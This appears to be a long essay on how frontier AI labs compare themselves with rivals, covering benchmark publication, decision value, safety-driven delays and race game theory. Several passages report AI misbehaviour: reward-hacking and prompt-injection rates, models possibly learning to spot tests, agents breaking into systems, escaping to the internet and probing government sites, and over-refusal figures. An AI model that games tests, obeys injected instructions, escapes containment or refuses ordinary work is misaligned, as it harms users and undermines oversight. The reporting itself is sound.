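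The most cynical explanation, that labs fear an unfavourable table will lose them sales, may explain some omissions but can't explain all of them. No lab has given this reason, and outsiders can only infer it from the pattern of omissions. It fits GPT-4.1, which was behind on coding when OpenAI announced it in a post aimed at programmers. GPT-5 is a poor fit, because it went to the top of the ECI on release and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.1's published score on SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI still left that favourable comparison out of its post for developers. OpenAI has since published several unfavourable comparisons.

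The most recently suggested reason is securities law. After OpenAI published its pretraining measurements in November 2026, several people urged Anthropic to publish its own, but Mowshowitz thought the law might make that hard. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period, when a company restricts what it says about itself, until December 14. Section 11 of the US Securities Act also lets investors sue if a registration statement (the S-1, filed before a share sale) omits an important fact it should have contained. If Anthropic published a revealing number after the sale, investors could ask why it wasn't in the S-1.

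Kaplan published Anthropic's measurements on December 4, ten days before the quiet period was due to end, so the risk evidently didn't stop the company. Microsoft had already published a figure for one of its own models, but it wasn't going public at the time, so its example is weaker evidence. In any case, the argument applies mainly to private facts that could change a company's value. A rival's score on a public benchmark isn't private, and a false claim to be ahead is probably a bigger legal risk than an accurate table.

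### Anthropic's early reluctance to lead

The last reason is the worry that public rankings feed a race, because a lab that sees itself falling behind may hurry. Whether they do depends on what each lab already knows and how it responds. Anthropic came closest to acting on this worry.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) says the company generally kept its research on improving models private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. The wording suggests that Claude had been ahead and that Anthropic waited for others to catch up. But Anthropic also argued that useful safety research needs frontier models, and it didn't promise to stay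 behind.

Some people who spoke with Anthropic privately came away with a stronger impression. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying roughly that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, because that would speed up the race. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model of that name, chief executive Dario Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a similar impression. The post says this was clearly the company's attitude around 2022 but not a hard public commitment, and criticises Anthropic for never clarifying it.

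The issue became contentious when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Its announcement said that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on economic grounds, arguing that OpenAI could charge high prices if it alone had the best model, whereas several comparable labs would weaken its pricing power and split the available investment. One commenter replied that this missed the main criticism, that Anthropic had lied about its plans. The economic argument is also incomplete, because a close contest might attract more total investment than a market with one clear winner.

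Whether Claude 3 meaningfully advanced the frontier depends on the comparison, and nobody had said how large an advance would count as meaningful. Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top of the ECI, but it scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on most of the benchmarks with scores for both. Anthropic's table left out GPT-4 Turbo.

The evidence doesn't support the accusation of lying, since most of it is people's recollections of private conversations. Amodei may have described an intention that his listeners took for a promise. Still, Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating its policy publicly before the launch, and its supporters had reason to feel misled. Any restraint it once intended has since ended, as Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score of any model in September 2026.

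The episode also shows why a lab that wants to avoid racing can't ignore its rivals. To stay just behind the frontier, it has to track privately where the frontier is. Outsiders can't check that it has stayed there unless someone publishes a comparison.

### Which reasons also apply to private tracking

| Reason | Does it count against publishing? | Does it count against private tracking? |
|---|---|---|
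| The lab can't test a rival's model at its best | Somewhat, though labels and caveats help | No, but the lab should allow for a larger error |
| Its own trend tells more than its rank | Only if the readers already use its models | It may justify spending less on tracking |
| Ranking invites training to the test | Yes, though omitting rivals barely helps | Yes, if managers make the rank a target |
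| Ranking feeds a race | Possibly | Yes, if the results make the lab hurry |
| Scores reveal strategy | Yes, for internal measures | No |
| Customers' own tasks matter more | No, but it counts against relying on benchmarks | No, but the lab should track rivals on those tasks |
| An unfavourable table costs sales | Yes, from the seller's point of view | No; a lab that is losing has more reason to look |
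| Securities law makes disclosure risky | Sometimes, around a share sale | Slightly |

The two serious objections to private tracking are that it could lead labs to train to the test and to race their rivals. Both depend on what a lab does with the results. A lab could let its safety team see a rival's scores without tying anyone's bonus or deadline to them. That separation may be hard to maintain, because staff also read about rivals in the news.

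The "slightly" in the last row comes from Mowshowitz's point about the S-1. If investors can complain that a company left out an important number it had, the company can avoid that risk by not measuring the number. This would be a bad reason for a lab not to find out how its models compare with its rivals' models, but a cautious lawyer might raise it.

Anthropic, at least, does score rivals' models on AECI, its internal capability index. According to IT之家, the figures Kaplan released in December include scores for four OpenAI models: 127 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. All four came out in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the list doesn't show how closely Anthropic follows OpenAI's current models.

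### What public comparison can do

A buyer or a regulator can't see a lab's private tracking and usually can't afford to repeat its tests, so published comparisons are most useful to them when someone outside the labs produces the numbers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this argument about safeguards, a model's defences against misuse. Without an independent measure, the public has only each lab's description of its own defences.

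Outsiders can compare the companies as well as their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks (their rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards). But these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A regulator can spot such gaps more easily by comparing several companies' rules.

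Public comparisons might also reward good behaviour if they rank models on it. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

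The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be noise, but the gap between Astra and the Claude models is less certain. If all 25 scenarios have equal weight, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. If it cheated in that one only a fifth of the time, it would score 0.8%. One or two scenarios that happen to suit OpenAI's models could therefore account for all of the second gap.

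Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating matters, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Real work probably offers fewer tempting loopholes than a test designed to contain them, so these figures are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how they will behave in real work.

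Models rank differently on different hazards. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, two Google models did best. Within 15 attempts, attackers got past Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agents read email from strangers would care more about these results than about the cheating results. Similarly, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs to know how the model behaves by default, because no supplier takes responsibility for it.

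Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", but it is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether it will. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations, and The Decoder gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. Astra's rate is 0.8%, but the tests differ too much for the lower rate to be evidence that OpenAI's models have improved. Someone would have to run the same scenarios on both models to show that.

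Labs can train for a conduct test just as they can for a maths test. Training a model not to cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios might make it more honest elsewhere, a wider benefit that memorising exam answers doesn't bring. But it might instead teach the model to recognise when someone is testing it. Keeping some scenarios private and changing them often would help show which has happened.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the labs it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers model developers security testing and comparisons with their peers. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly on both cheating and prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured Nvidia.

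Labs can themselves publish unflattering comparisons of how their models behave. In the joint tests of August 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, cooperating with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and make drugs. OpenAI's tests found that the Claude models avoided false statements partly by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time. Both companies published their results, even though each gave its own customers a reason to prefer the other's product for some uses.

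## When a rival's score should change a development plan

A lab that tracks its rivals will collect far more results than it can act on. Before making a comparison, it can ask whether any plausible result would change one of its decisions. If not, the comparison is useless for planning, however accurate it is. Otherwise, the comparison is worth what the lab can expect to gain by deciding after it sees the result instead of before, which decision theorists call the value of information.

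### A worked example

Suppose a lab can pay for one research programme, in either coding or mathematics. Coding research is worth 10 if the lab trails its rival at coding, because it could win back customers, and 4 if the lab already leads. Mathematics research is worth 7 either way. The lab thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it trails at coding.

Without a comparison, coding research has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and mathematics has 7, so the lab chooses mathematics. A perfect comparison would let it switch to coding whenever it trails, raising its expected value to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, a gain of 1.2.

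Now suppose the comparison is right only 70% of the time, whichever lab is ahead. The chance that it shows the lab trailing is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. The lab actually trails in 0.28 of that 0.46, or 61% of such cases. After that result, coding research is worth about 7.65, and the lab should switch to it. After the opposite result, it should stay with mathematics. The expected value is 0.46 × 7.65 + 0.54 × 7 = 7.3, so the noisy comparison adds only 0.3.

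The value falls this fast because a mistaken switch to coding loses 3, as much as a correct one gains. A comparison that is right with probability a adds 3a − 1.8 if a is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise.

If mathematics research is worth 9 instead of 7, the noisy comparison adds nothing. Even after a result that shows the lab trailing, coding research is worth only 7.65, so the lab would choose mathematics either way. A perfect comparison would still add 0.4, but an imperfect one would have to be right more than 88% of the time to be useful.

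Many real comparisons between leading models are too close to meet such standards. When Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points on the ECI in September 2026, the chance that it was truly ahead was about 62%, if the errors in the two scores were independent. If the lab in the example scored behind its rival by an equally narrow margin, its estimated chance of trailing would rise from 40% to 52%. When mathematics is worth 7, coding becomes the better choice at 50%, so switching to coding would gain the lab about 0.1.

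The lab also has to subtract the comparison's cost from its value. If one unit of value is $1 million, the noisy comparison is worth at most $300,000, which is less than it costs to run GPT-6 Astra once at every effort level on both of ARC Prize's harnesses.

No research manager knows payoffs this precisely, but the method can work with less precision. With mathematics at 7, the manager only has to judge whether the lab is more likely than not to be trailing. A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts only what the lab values. A lab that cares about launching early and ignores the risk to everyone else will count a comparison as a gain if it leads the lab to skip a safety test.

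### Research, releases, prices and testing

To choose between research projects as in the example, a lab needs scores on the particular skill instead of a general index, preferably from its own tests using the same harness for both models. Publishing the result wouldn't help the lab choose. Often the research would be equally useful whatever the rival scored, and then the lab can skip the comparison. For example, OpenAI's agents are still poor at writing the code that serves models, and improving them at this would save OpenAI's engineers time however well Anthropic's agents did.

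A lab choosing a release date most wants to know when its rivals will launch their next models and how good those models will be. Public scores help little because they are nearly always for models already on sale. The lab has to rely on rivals' past timing, their announcements and what customers with early access pass on, all of which it can study privately. It may guess wrong and launch too soon. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) mentions speculation that OpenAI rushed GPT-5.5 out without much polish, though nobody has shown that it did.

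Pricing decisions are different because they depend on what customers believe. If a lab's private tests show that its model finishes office work more reliably than a rival's, the lab can't charge more for that until buyers find out. So a public comparison can be valuable even if the lab learns nothing from it. The most useful comparisons give the cost per completed task, with each model run in the harness customers would use. Per-token price lists are easier to find but leave out how many tokens each model needs.

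How long a lab tests a model should depend mainly on what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI couldn't have settled that question by looking at a rival's score. A lab can use a comparison to estimate how far it would fall behind by waiting, and sometimes how much danger its model would add to what is already available.

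For this decision, labs most lack a comparison of safety practices. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed shared standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable practices. OpenAI can't find that out by buying access to Claude. Anthropic or an outside evaluator would have to disclose it, at least to the other labs. Still, OpenAI paused training in September 2026 without this information, so it may have had little value for that decision, though it might have changed how long OpenAI was willing to wait.

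### When a rival's progress moved a lab

The best-known reaction to a rival is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, without a table of benchmark scores. The following month, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times, from a memo and an audio recording, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products. Fortune (2023) describes a "code red" over the threat to Google's dominance in search. According to Quartz, Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, and the executive Sissie Hsiao asked for "quality over speed, but fast".

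Google announced the chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. It ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had. Google's main discovery in those weeks was probably that very large numbers of people wanted to talk to a language model, and that some of them might stop using a search page full of advertisements, rather than that OpenAI had a better model. A benchmark comparison of LaMDA with OpenAI's model would probably have made little difference to the decision, whichever model scored higher.

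The causes are harder to separate in the reaction to R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases".

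OpenAI released its o3-mini model four days later, but it had planned the release before R1 came out. Altman had announced on January 17 that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks. R1 more clearly affected OpenAI's decision to show users more of its model's reasoning. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, while OpenAI had mostly hidden its own models' reasoning. In February OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's, and Altman credited R1 with the change of mind. R1's scores must have mattered, since few people would have cared about a cheap model that was far behind o1. But the low price, the open weights and the downloads all arrived in the same week, and the scores alone might not have had this effect.

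OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure*, citing the Financial Times' account of an internal memo, reports that Altman wanted to strengthen ChatGPT and that OpenAI was delaying other products. The delayed projects reportedly included advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which took first place on the ECI from OpenAI. The Gemini app had also grown to about 650 million monthly users.

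The alarm could have come from the scores or from the risk of losing users. Altman responded by moving staff to the chatbot, which suggests that users mattered more. OpenAI did return to the top of the ECI on December 11, nine days after news of the memo, but that is too little time to train a frontier model. At most, the code red helped OpenAI finish a nearly complete model or release it sooner.

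None of these cases is good evidence that a benchmark score alone changed a lab's plans. But newspapers cover emergencies, not routine decisions such as a research manager moving five people to another project after seeing a rival's coding results. Scores may therefore influence ordinary planning more than these cases suggest.

### Do customers follow the rankings?

If customers move to whichever model ranks first, a lab has a commercial reason to care about small differences in scores. Reporters often assume that customers do this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both leading labs as trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable model. The public evidence that customers switch this way is weak and mixed.

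Gemini gained users quickly while programmers mostly preferred other companies' tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) gives Google's own figure of 900 million regular Gemini users in May, more than double the number a year earlier. At about the same time, fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts preferred Gemini for coding. Google has built Gemini into its most important products, so it can gain users who never looked at a ranking. Gemini's best scores may also have attracted some users, but the total doesn't show how many.

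People who use AI to write software seem more willing to switch. Second Thoughts reports that many insiders went back to OpenAI's tools after the release of GPT-5.5, which people widely considered about equal to Claude Opus 4.7. This is consistent with capability driving their choices, but OpenAI had also improved its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic was having frequent outages. The report is also based on one observer's impression, with no count of how many insiders switched.

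Demand can also surge for a model that isn't first. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026 strained OpenAI's computers so much that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. On its release day, Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But it led on many other tests, and much of the load could have come from existing subscribers trying the new model. For a few weeks, at least, a higher rank couldn't have brought OpenAI more Pro subscribers, because it wasn't accepting new ones.

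Price and convenience, which capability rankings mostly leave out, can outweigh a clear lead. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Mowshowitz called it the best public model in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but gave four reasons why another model was often a better choice. Fable 5 was slower and more expensive than Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, and other models were still better at some tasks. Its safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary requests, and users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says rivals also use the company's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

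A better study would track usage when a ranking changed but the models stayed the same. Artificial Analysis accidentally created these conditions in September 2026, when revisions to its index erased Fable 5.1's lead over Astra within a week. A company that routes requests to many labs' models could check whether its customers moved towards Astra on the days of the revisions. The surge in usage around launch would complicate the analysis, but it would be reasonable to study customers who had already tried both models. Until someone does this, a lab shouldn't assume that gaining a point or two on an index will bring in customers.

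### Giving up ground for safety

In 2026 both leading labs accepted delays that they described as costly.

| Delay | Length | Typical frontier progress in that time, on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About 4 months (February to June) | 4.7 points |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days (September) | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks (November to January 2027) | 1.6 points |

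Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them for defence. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An Anthropic product manager told Axios that even the June release was "deliberately more conservative".

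A private comparison could have helped Anthropic decide how long it could wait. Public rankings would have misled both Anthropic and its rivals. OpenAI's models held first place on the ECI from December until June, but for four of those months, by Amodei's account, Anthropic had the stronger model. However, Anthropic was waiting because of what Mythos could do to other people's software, which didn't depend on OpenAI's scores.

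Some observers doubted Anthropic's stated reason for waiting. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for not having enough computers to serve the model. The second explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's services were visibly short of computing power that spring. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, took the company's word because it had publicly identified numerous bugs and had persuaded the largest technology and security firms to cooperate. That is good evidence that Mythos was dangerous, but Anthropic could also have been waiting because it was short of computing power.

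Training pauses are harder to observe from outside than restricted releases. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI said the resulting security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Four days before OpenAI announced that pause, Anthropic said it would not need one if it followed its own safeguards. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks after incidents in July. The press reports don't make clear whether that pause was already under way when Anthropic said it would not need one.

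Reports also disagree about when OpenAI's September pause began. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start around September 20. But KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. The AP reporter probably mistook the date of the announcement for the start of the pause. Nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected the date by watching its products.

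No one could have confirmed the pause from benchmark scores, because 0.4 ECI points is far less than the uncertainty in a leading model's score. OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage as real, and it may have been, because stopping a large training run also delays the people and experiments that depend on it.

Outside reviewers have only partly checked OpenAI's security. Earlier in 2026, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

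Anthropic's latest delay is the hardest to check because the model doesn't exist yet. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and might wait longer. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports his argument that six weeks is significant when only a few months separate the leading American labs. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top of the ECI.

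The software blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But the same post contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on October 26, that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way.

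The blog also makes a weaker point, that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on November 9. A model that starts pretraining in November wouldn't reach customers for months, so a real delay wouldn't have changed that autumn's products. The blog also mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

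Amodei claims more broadly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is difficult even for insiders to check, because they would need to know what the company would otherwise have done. The dates of training runs are easier to check. Evaluators working inside a lab could compare its planning documents with the logs of its training computers and report when a run was due to start and when it did. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, although Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised.

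Rivals need this kind of evidence as much as the public does. A lab that pauses for two weeks loses no ground if its rival does the same, but it can count on that only if it can check whether the rival really stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

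## Whether knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous

A lab that asks for proof that its rival has paused assumes that more knowledge makes a race safer. The best-known formal model of an AI race casts some doubt on this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and concludes that the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

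Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. With e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

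### Two teams that know everything

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of building a successful AI would be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader pays only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or es > Δ.

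The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the follower has nothing to gain:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces that chance to 20%, and at 0.5 or more the leader takes every precaution. The follower never wins, but the leader cuts safety because it knows the follower is close enough to overtake it.

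### Two teams that know less

In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, capability affects the score more than dropping precautions does.

If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose the same safety level, s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains esε/µ. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut makes its AI less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose that level, or 1 if that is lower.

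If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), again up to 1. Strong teams expect to win, so they can be careful. A disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
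|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, but a lab can't choose that. In 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, and Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to knowing nothing about their own chances. A lab that tests its own models every week knows a good deal about them, so its choice is between the last two columns. For that choice, the paper's headline claim is too strong. In the third row, the teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when enmity and µ are low. At e = 0.5, sharing the information lowers the risk unless µ is above about 1.67.

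The pattern changes with µ because the risk that two teams are close together falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the risk that both are weak falls faster, in proportion to 1/µ².

### Races that luck can decide

In this model, the smallest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They model two states racing for a military technology, and the probability that the first one wins is

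1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where k is capability minus safety. The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at m = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

For enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Cutting corners improves a state's chances by less in a less decisive race, so states that know they are close become much more careful. If each state knows only its own capability, a weak one still suspects it is behind and keeps taking risks.

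Even above that threshold, publicity doesn't always do much harm. At the same settings and with unlimited decisiveness, the 2013 formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private. Publicity does the most damage when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the rivals are bitter enemies, and skill matters enough that both are unlikely to be weak. It helps when luck plays a large part, or when it shows a moderately hostile follower that the leader is too far ahead to catch.

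A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state holds back from doing this unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of that work, report that a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile.

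### When labs can react to each other

In all the models of information so far, each side chooses its safety level once. Real labs can also use information to change course in response to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where full-speed development is 1, and the risk of disaster begins when the best AI model gets ahead of safety research.

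If that risk is low, the firms race whatever they know. If it is high enough, they can stay level while doing safety research, even if each learns of the other's progress very late. Between these levels of risk, the delay matters. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, where L is the delay between building a model and releasing it. With g = 0.5 and a four-month delay, the lead equals two months of full-speed progress. Beyond a certain delay, cheating becomes worthwhile and restraint breaks down. So in this middle range, more openness about unreleased models, which a launch table doesn't provide, can make the race safer.

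Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other will never stop. In one example, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, and each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, both firms may stop immediately. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, they always race until disaster, because each would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

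Firms need very little trust in each other to avoid this problem. With the same numbers, the dangerous middle range disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that its rival would stop. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every other lab paused too, so those two firms may well trust each other more than that.

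Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a rival's intentions can matter as much as its capabilities. They model two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. In their model, a catastrophe can harm a state more than winning would benefit it, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy (e = 1). When the two states are nearly level, both race unless they fear catastrophe a great deal. With more fear, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, which fits the finding that less decisive races are safer.

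### How people respond to falling behind

There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but also raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The main planned comparison, between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, showed no difference in how often people chose the unsafe option. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

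The results about rivals come from analyses the researchers added afterwards. A player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had about 1.8 times the odds of making one too. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in a model that left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. The experiment never hid the race from anyone, so it can't show whether people who don't know their position behave more safely.

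### Being wrong about a rival

The formula s = min(1, Δ/e) also implies that a leader can make disaster more likely by underestimating its lead. Suppose its true lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If it wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%.

Overestimating the lead is less dangerous. Suppose the lead is really 0.1, but the leader believes it is 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. A follower who knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 30%, compared with 80% if the leader had known its real lead. In this model, a lab is most dangerous to everyone else when it thinks its rivals are closer than they are.

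Emery-Xu and colleagues find a parallel in the supposed missile gap of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

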